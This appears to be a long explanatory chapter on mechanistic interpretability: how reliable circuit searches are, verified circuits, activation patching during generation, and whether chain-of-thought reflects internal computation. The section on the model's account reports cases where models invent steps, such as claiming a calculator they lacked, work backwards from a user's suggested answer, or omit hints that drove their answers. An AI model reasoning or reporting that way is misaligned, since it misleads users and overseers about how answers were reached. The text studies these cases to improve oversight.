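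As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The count of 85 circuits probably overstates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be other circuits in the set with unnecessary parts added. The competing interpretations of the same circuit are harder to dismiss, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

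Having several explanations that fit a model's behaviour matters more for some purposes than for others. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, any of several explanations may work equally well for someone who only wants to predict or steer a model. But two explanations that agree on all the tested inputs can disagree on a new one, and safety work is often concerned with new inputs.

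### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in language models. The models had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, for example to continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They built five sets of prompts for this task, four with rare, fairly rare, fairly common or very common words and one with a mixture. They ran the ACDC search three times for each set in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

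In the largest model, two circuits for the same kind of word shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, and circuits for different kinds shared 36.6%. Repeating the search with new words of the same kind changed the circuit almost as much as switching to a different kind. A difference between one circuit for rare words and one for common words is therefore not enough to conclude that the model handles them by different mechanisms.

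To test whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared for all five sets and added those found for only one. Connections specific to rare words should help mainly on rare words. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words they came from and by 73 points on the others, while random connections raised it by one point. Across the five models, the gain on other words was 81 to 97% of the gain on the words the connections came from. Connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets were enough to recover at least 99% of the missing accuracy in all but the smallest model.

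Swapping activations between prompts supports the same conclusion. In the four larger models, copying the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another with a different kind of word made the model give the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

Whole circuits were less interchangeable than these figures suggest. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. The pattern did not recur on a second task, verb agreement, where structurally different circuits again worked well on each other's prompts.

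The study also measured how much a looser test can inflate a circuit's measured accuracy. This test, which many studies use, keeps all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those that the search discarded. For the connections common to all five sets, it raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. In the largest model, accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%, which would have made this small core look nearly complete.

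A finding of "no real difference" is only informative if the method can detect one. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads and answering from the table depended on the MLPs. The same search and tests found a clear difference between the rules. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

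The control shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when they are cleanly separate, which may be easier than detecting the overlapping mechanisms of a pretrained model. The main results come from only one family of fairly small models and two simple tasks, and the circuits do not distinguish token positions or features within a component. A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on the original words remained in every model. It disappeared under zero ablation, but this is weak evidence against it because zero ablation reduced the larger models to near chance.

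Some differences between circuits come from the prompts rather than from chance in the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced IOI circuits one prompt at a time and found that they fall into families by sentence template. They also cite a second study by Méloux's group, in which gradient-based attribution scores varied greatly from input to input. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times, keeping the connections found in most runs, and testing each circuit on the others' prompts before concluding that the mechanisms differ. This takes a lot of computation, as the 75 circuits needed about 736 GPU-hours.

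### Proofs instead of samples

All these tests use a finite sample of prompts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that a circuit stays close to the full network for every input in a range. They build a combined network that runs the original and the circuit on the same input. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, then tries to prove that the two sets of logits differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input within a small distance of the given examples.

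A second guarantee ensures that the circuit matches the network whatever values replace the other components' activations, as long as some input in the chosen range produces those values. The researcher no longer has to choose between zeros and averages, but still has to choose the range.

The search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. On four image-recognition datasets, circuits found by ordinary searches, which checked sample inputs, stayed within the tolerance over the whole input range in only 10 to 47% of cases. The verified circuits always did, because the search requires proof of it, and they were only slightly larger. Finding a verified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes, while the ordinary search took less than a second.

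Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". In their example, a network computes the XOR of six components, and its output always equals x₂. The first component outputs x₂, and the second and third both output x₁. A circuit made of these three components works because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so it seems minimal. But removing the second and third together leaves the first, which works on its own. Testing one removal at a time can therefore miss a smaller working circuit inside the one being tested.

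The search does guarantee this if adding components to a working circuit can never break it. Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees together have this property under certain conditions. The IOI circuit lacks this property under ordinary tests. When Shi and colleagues removed its connections one after another, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, as one would expect because some of its heads lower the right name's score.

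Even a proof does not show that a circuit is unique. The fourth component in the same example outputs x₁ XOR x₂, so the second and fourth together also give x₂. This two-component circuit has no unnecessary parts and shares no components with the circuit that consists of the first component alone.

So far the method works only on small networks. Hadad and colleagues used standard models from an annual verification competition, and the circuits they found had between about 5 and 66 neurons or image filters. They tested no language models and acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art networks. Applying the method to text would also require deciding which range of inputs the proof should cover, because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixel brightness can.

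### Predicting something new

A circuit earns more trust if it predicts behaviour that nobody used to find it. The IOI circuit works by detecting which name has occurred twice, so it should get into trouble if both names have. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the one that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away:

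| Prompts | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The middle row rules out the explanation that any extra sentence confuses the model. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The model still prefers the right name in over three quarters of cases, and the circuit doesn't explain how. On these prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which cannot happen in the sentences Wang and colleagues analysed.

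Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, made a more demanding prediction. They first found that GPT-2 medium, a larger model, has the main parts of the IOI circuit, with some differences. For example, its negative name mover attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score.

They then studied a task that looks unrelated to IOI. The prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Path patching showed that it used many of the same attention heads for both tasks. Some detect the repeated object name, and many of the heads that copy names in the IOI task copy colours in this one. Of the 32 heads most important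 to either task, 25 were important to both.

The tasks differed mainly in how the model chose what to copy. In the IOI task, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the wrong name, while in the colour task, other heads direct them towards the right object. When Merullo and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing among the three colours would give. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but their signal didn't help because it was spread over all the colours, including the right one.

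This suggested that the model would do better if the inhibition heads worked as they do in the IOI task. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave that way, and accuracy on the questions about colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit, which was found on sentences about names. These changes are stronger evidence than the accuracy alone, because optimised edits can improve a model's answers even at randomly chosen heads.

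### Judging a published circuit

Few published circuits come with all the evidence one would want. These questions help to find the gaps:

1. Does the circuit consist of heads, connections or connections at particular tokens, and did the researchers ablate at that same level?
2. What did they put in place of the ablated activations, and does the score hold up with other reasonable choices?
3. How well does the circuit match the model on individual prompts, including the worst ones?
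4. Do the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same components, including sets that someone chose to cause trouble?
5. Does the circuit do better than random circuits of the same size or larger, and can one remove parts of it without loss?
6. Do repeated searches on new prompts find the same connections, and if not, do the different circuits work on each other's prompts?
7. Has the explanation correctly predicted behaviour on new inputs that a simpler explanation would not have predicted?

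## Explaining text written over many steps

Most of the experiments so far explain a single next token, but a model's answer may be thousands of tokens long. For each token, the model picks from its output probabilities, often partly at random, adds the token to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

A change to an early activation can affect a much later word in two ways. It can change the text the model generates, which then becomes part of the model's input. It can also change the keys and values stored at earlier positions, which attention heads read at each new step. This second route can carry more information, because the text records only which tokens were selected, while the keys and values can hold anything the earlier layers computed.

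### Separating the two routes

Suppose a model continues the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin, which is in the Central time zone". A researcher replaces its "Texas" features with "California" ones at the last token of the prompt, "is". The model now writes "Sacramento, which is in the Pacific time zone". The patch flipped the city, and the rest followed. To find out whether it also affected the time zone directly, the researcher can combine both sets of activations with both cities (the numbers are invented):

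| Activations at "is" | City in the text | Probability of "Pacific" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Austin | 2% |
| Patched | Austin | 5% |
| Original | Sacramento | 94% |
| Patched | Sacramento | 96% |

Typing "Sacramento" into an unpatched run has nearly the full effect, while patching the activations and keeping "Austin" has almost none. In mediation analysis, the written city is called the mediator. The patch did cause "Pacific", but almost entirely by changing the written city, so the patched features are the wrong place to look for information about time zones.

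A researcher who lets generation continue after a patch is comparing the first and last rows. This comparison gives the total effect of the patch on what the model writes. But after the first changed token, the two runs contain different text, so a later difference could come from the patch directly or from the changed text. Random sampling also makes unpatched runs differ from each other, so the comparison needs many samples.

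The first two rows hold the text fixed, a technique called teacher forcing. Both runs contain the same tokens, so the researcher can compare them position by position. The result applies only to that text, which the patched model might rarely write. It can also understate a patch's practical importance. For example, raising the probability of "Sacramento" from 45% to 55% seems like a small change, but it can determine the rest of the continuation.

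*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) uses the fixed-text design. It takes two runs that have diverged, gives both the same next six tokens, and copies the residual stream from one run into the other at different layers and positions. In each model tested, the best patch for each prompt removed, on average, all of the measured difference between the runs' predictions. Because the best patch was selected by searching over layers and positions, this result shows only that some strong route through the activations exists.

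It can be hard to guess where the relevant information is stored. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) studies prompts containing a value that someone later changes. Replacing the stored keys and values at that position barely affected the model's decision, because the model had already computed a conclusion and stored it at later tokens, such as punctuation and line breaks. The researchers had to replace the keys and values at many of these tokens to update the decision. The study looked at prompts, but models store the text they generate in the same way, so a patch at the original source of some information can fail because the model has already copied the result elsewhere.

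### Single decisions in a fixed line of reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues held the text fixed to study deductive reasoning. Their prompts contain facts and rules made of single letters, and worked examples in a compact notation. One step might list the known facts A, K and F, apply Rule 4 to A, and derive D. In four models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters, most of the uncertainty was about three decisions: which fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. The models were confident about most other tokens, such as brackets.

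For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts of equal length that called for different choices, and supplied the reasoning text for both. They patched heads at the token just before the decision. Patching about 3% of all heads restored most of the clean behaviour in a corrupted run, and corrupting the same heads in a clean run removed most of it. The heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers, and their effect was more spread out.

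Ablating the decision heads sharply reduced accuracy on two established logic benchmarks, while ablating the same number of random heads had little effect. The models still wrote reasoning in the right format, so correctly formatted steps are not evidence that the underlying logic is intact. Scores on a general-knowledge test also fell, though by less, which means the heads contribute to other tasks too.

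These results explain single choices when the reasoning so far is correct, but in free generation it often isn't. On the synthetic problems, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of steps right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for heads that follow the overall strategy, such as the order in which the worked examples go through the facts. The effects of these heads were weaker and varied between models and prompt formats.

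### Moving activations out of written reasoning

Models solve many problems better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Researchers can study what those steps contribute by copying activations from a run with written reasoning into a run that answers immediately.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short arithmetic word problems. For each token of the reasoning, they copied each head's output to the same position in the direct-answer run, just after "The answer is". "Sequential" in the title therefore describes where the activations come from. They measured the effect only on the first token of the answer.

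No single head made a meaningful difference. The researchers then grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group, and patched them all together. They measured how far the output probabilities were from those of the run with reasoning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.693. The patch reduced the divergence from 0.387 to 0.242 and closed 18% of the gap in the right answer's lead over its strongest rival. Random activations did not produce the same improvement.

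Activations from a different problem reduced the divergence to 0.259, which is 88% of the reduction produced by activations from the same problem. Most of the shift therefore can't come from the solution itself, and may come from something more general, such as information that a certain kind of number comes next. Dura and colleagues also chose the heads for each problem using the measure they then reported, which favours large effects.

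Ablating heads while a model writes its reasoning can also damage the text that later steps depend on. In their ablation test, zeroing the selected heads during the reasoning lowered accuracy from 66% to 0%, compared with 38% for random heads. But some of the ablated runs lost the phrase "The answer is", mixed in material from the worked example, or garbled numbers. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the ablation damaged the reasoning or only the model's ability to write a usable answer.

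In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) let the model keep generating text after the patch. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,319 grade-school maths problems. Each patch copied the residual stream at one reasoning token into the last position of a prompt with the instruction to give only the final number. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of problems, at least one patch led to the right answer.

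That last figure is high partly because a problem counts as solved if any patch works, and a 150-token solution allows about 2,400 patches. Individual patches succeeded about 20% of the time in early layers and 30% in middle and late ones. The content of the activations matters, since only 20.7% of the successful patches still worked when the researchers replaced the vector with a random one of the same length.

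What the model wrote after the patch suggests how the successes came about:

| Llama's output after the patch | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

When the patched model answered immediately, it did little better than the 8.7% it managed without a patch. Many patches may have worked by making the model ignore the instruction not to show its steps, after which it solved the problem in writing. Activations from verbs, which often set off full reasoning, succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 13% for activations from the numbers used in a calculation. This would also explain why patches led to correct answers on all but six of the 211 problems that the model had got wrong with written reasoning, since thousands of patches can set off many new attempts.

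Some activations seem to carry an answer. When Mehrafarin and colleagues let the model generate fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, activations from the last quarter of the reasoning recovered the most problems, though only after a search over at least 50 locations. Patching in activations from the reasoning on a different problem would help show whether the patch supplies the solution or prompts the model to work it out. If the model still reasoned its way to the right answer, the patch couldn't have supplied the solution.

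### Correcting and corrupting an answer midway

With random sampling, the same prompt can produce a true statement on one run and a false one on the next. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used this to compare runs that start from identical activations. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times, and 27 prompts produced at least two correct and two false completions. The paired runs had identical probabilities for the first token and usually diverged right after it. Therefore, although the model's components set the odds of a false completion, a random draw, rather than any difference between components, determined which runs produced one.

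Akarlar then copied the residual stream at the first generated token from correct runs into false ones, and vice versa, and let generation continue. Each figure comes from 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. At the best layer for each direction, activations from a false run turned 87.5% of correct runs false, while activations from a correct run fixed only 33.3% of false ones. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16%. Akarlar concludes that false continuations are easy to enter and hard to leave, like a basin that a ball rolls into.

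The controls support a modest corrective effect from patching. Resampling the prompt without a patch gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time, and patching from a different prompt or from another false run gave 12.5%. The main patch gave 33.3%, but this was the best result from many layers, and its difference from the different-prompt control was borderline (p = 0.056).

The larger number is harder to interpret, because if resampling gives a correct answer only about a tenth of the time, the model tends to get these prompts wrong anyway. A fair baseline for corruption would let correct runs continue from the same point without a patch, or patch them from other correct runs. Akarlar's four patching conditions and the resampling baseline include neither comparison, so part of the asymmetry may reflect how rarely the model gets these prompts right.

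Akarlar also reports that correction takes sustained effort, because patching layer 20 over four steps fixed 33.3% of runs, while patching it at one step fixed 12.5%. But elsewhere in the paper, a single patch at the same layer and step fixes 29.2% or 33.3% of runs. The single-patch results amount to three, seven and eight successes out of 24, which vary too much to support a claim about how many steps a correction needs.

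### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues used poetry to test whether Claude Haiku 3.5 prepares for words it has yet to write. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It had candidate rhymes before it began the second line, rather than improvising until the last word and then looking for one. At the line break, the attribution graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit", which features for the sound of "it" had activated.

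The researchers tested this with both designs. First they kept the words of the second line fixed and altered features at one earlier token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". The probabilities for the last word changed only when they altered features at the line break. The line break stayed the same in the text, so the effect must have travelled through stored activations.

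The researchers then let the model write the whole line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". The planned word also influenced earlier words in the line, such as "like", which sets up a comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. One line that had ended in "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

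This is good evidence that the model can represent a later word and write towards it. It is less clear how often it does this. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked features for the planned words or because the model doesn't always plan. Each plan covered only one short line, which is a much smaller task than organising an essay.

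### The model's account and the researcher's

A step-by-step explanation can be a researcher's account of a model's internal steps, such as a feature for Dallas activating one for Texas, or the reasoning the model writes in its output. The written reasoning may not match the internal steps.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for 36 + 59, it answered 95. Asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum as near 92 and another that computed its last digit, 5. The model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, separately from learning to add.

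In that example the explanation came after the answer. Reasoning written beforehand is different because the model can use it, and three further cases show how the relation can vary:

- **The steps matched.** A problem required the square root of 0.64. The model wrote that it was 0.8, and the graph showed it working out the square root of 64.
- **The steps were invented.** The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do in its head. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, only what looked like a guess.
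- **The steps ran backwards.** The same cosine appeared in a problem whose next step was to multiply by 5, and the user suggested a final answer of 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

When the model worked backwards from the user's suggested answer, suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved it away from 0.8. When the suggested answer was changed, the model changed its reasoning to fit, whereas in the square-root problem it kept computing 8 whatever the user suggested. Someone who read only the model's text would have had little reason to doubt the "0.8".

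The evidence for the invented steps is weaker because it rests on finding no real calculation in an incomplete graph. The model might, for instance, have favoured certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1. Lindsey and colleagues also chose these problems with a good idea of what they would find. Their graphs don't show why the model used the hint, since the method freezes attention.

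### How often written reasoning reveals what drove the answer

The backwards case suggests a test that works without looking inside a model. Researchers add a hint to a question, select the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied this test to 12 reasoning models. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had influenced the response. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

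The rates depend partly on how the reasoning is graded. Claude Sonnet judged that OLMo-3.1-32B-Think acknowledged the hint in 81.0% of cases, while a second grading method gave 71.9%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the second method gave the higher rate, 94.7% against Claude Sonnet's 84.9%. The study dates from March 2026, before the strongest current models appeared, and the rates vary too much between models to safely assume that any one figure applies to the newer ones.

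Mentioning a hint is also an imperfect sign of honest reasoning. Dura and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's argument that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer. The hint may have changed the written steps, which may then have changed the answer. Testing this requires intervening on the reasoning itself.

One option is to edit the text. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) used a second model to rewrite the intermediate steps so that they led to a wrong conclusion, then had the original model finish from there. The written steps influenced the answer much more than the hidden-vector steps that some visual models use instead. This shows that the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The test doesn't show how the model produced the original steps, and a model that worked backwards from a hint could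 still pass.

Another option is to leave the text alone and patch the activations at the reasoning tokens. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced those activations with ones from a run without reasoning and measured how much the log-probability of the answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen other tokens. At each layer,

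score = (drop for reasoning − drop for controls) / (drop for reasoning + drop for controls)

with negative or negligible values set to zero. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching the controls lowers it by 0.2, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

Averaged over layers, scores for 11 models ranged from 0.000 to 0.123. These low averages don't necessarily mean that the models mostly ignore what they write. If a model read its reasoning in the first five of 30 layers and copied what it needed to the answer position, patching the reasoning tokens in the other 25 layers would do nothing. The average could then not exceed 5/30, or 0.17, even if the answer depended entirely on the reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues caution that a low score at a layer doesn't prove the model bypassed its reasoning.

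The ranking raises further doubts. DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot, scored 0.014, ten times Qwen3-8B's score. The results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which may be a mistake. Comparing scores within a single model is more useful. On maths problems, scores tended to be higher for questions that needed longer calculations.

Written reasoning can let a model solve a task even when the attention heads it needs to answer directly are disabled. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), zeroing three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a visual matching task to chance, but the model still scored 100% when allowed to reason in writing. A circuit found for immediate answers may therefore explain little about how the same model answers after written reasoning.

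### Reasoning without visible text

Some experimental models pass vectors instead of words from step to step, so there is no text to read or edit. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a three-layer model of this kind that takes six hidden steps before answering. They trained it on problems with known intermediate values. For example, given the inputs 3, 4 and 5, it should compute 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, and answer with the remainder after division by 50, which is 16.

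A probe could read the intermediate value, 13 in this example, at all six hidden steps, but patching showed that most of those copies made no difference. Liang and Pan corrupted the second input and restored clean activations at one position at a time. Restoring the activations at the marker just before the hidden steps could bring accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first hidden step recovered about 80% and the second about 70% in the earlier layers, while restoring the later steps recovered nothing. Restoring the third input at the hidden steps had no effect, but restoring it at the answer position could recover everything, so the model combined it with the intermediate value only at the end.

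With four or more calculations in a row, the model, which had been trained to imitate written steps, no longer showed a full chain. Usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic, since multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so most of the earlier information no longer matters and the model can skip it. When they divided by a prime number, multiplying by anything except zero preserved all the earlier information, but accuracy fell and the signs of step-by-step work weakened or disappeared.

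### Longer texts and larger models

The patching studies of written reasoning mostly use models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and problems that take a few sentences to solve. Nguyen and colleagues' logic puzzles follow a template, and Akarlar prompts models for a single fact or the rest of a sentence. The Claude Haiku 3.5 cases involve a larger commercial model, but they are individual examples chosen partly because the method worked on them. None of this is direct evidence about how a model writes a report or program over thousands of tokens.

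Computing time is one obstacle. Dura and colleagues needed about 30 seconds on one GPU to patch every head from a single reasoning token in a model with half a billion parameters. At that rate, a 1,000-token chain of thought would take over eight hours, and the result would cover only the first token of the answer.

Errors also accumulate over many steps. Suppose a long answer depends on 20 decisions and an explanation correctly predicts each one 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, it predicts the whole sequence only about 12% of the time. An explanation that works well for one token can therefore be a poor explanation of why a long text ended up as it did.

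Claims about particular decisions are easier to support. A researcher can look for the few tokens where the model was unsure and the choice mattered, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and trace those with the text held fixed. The researcher can then insert the alternative token into an unpatched run to see how much of the later text follows from that token alone. To measure the remaining effect of a patch, the researcher has to sample many continuations from the same point, with and without the patch.
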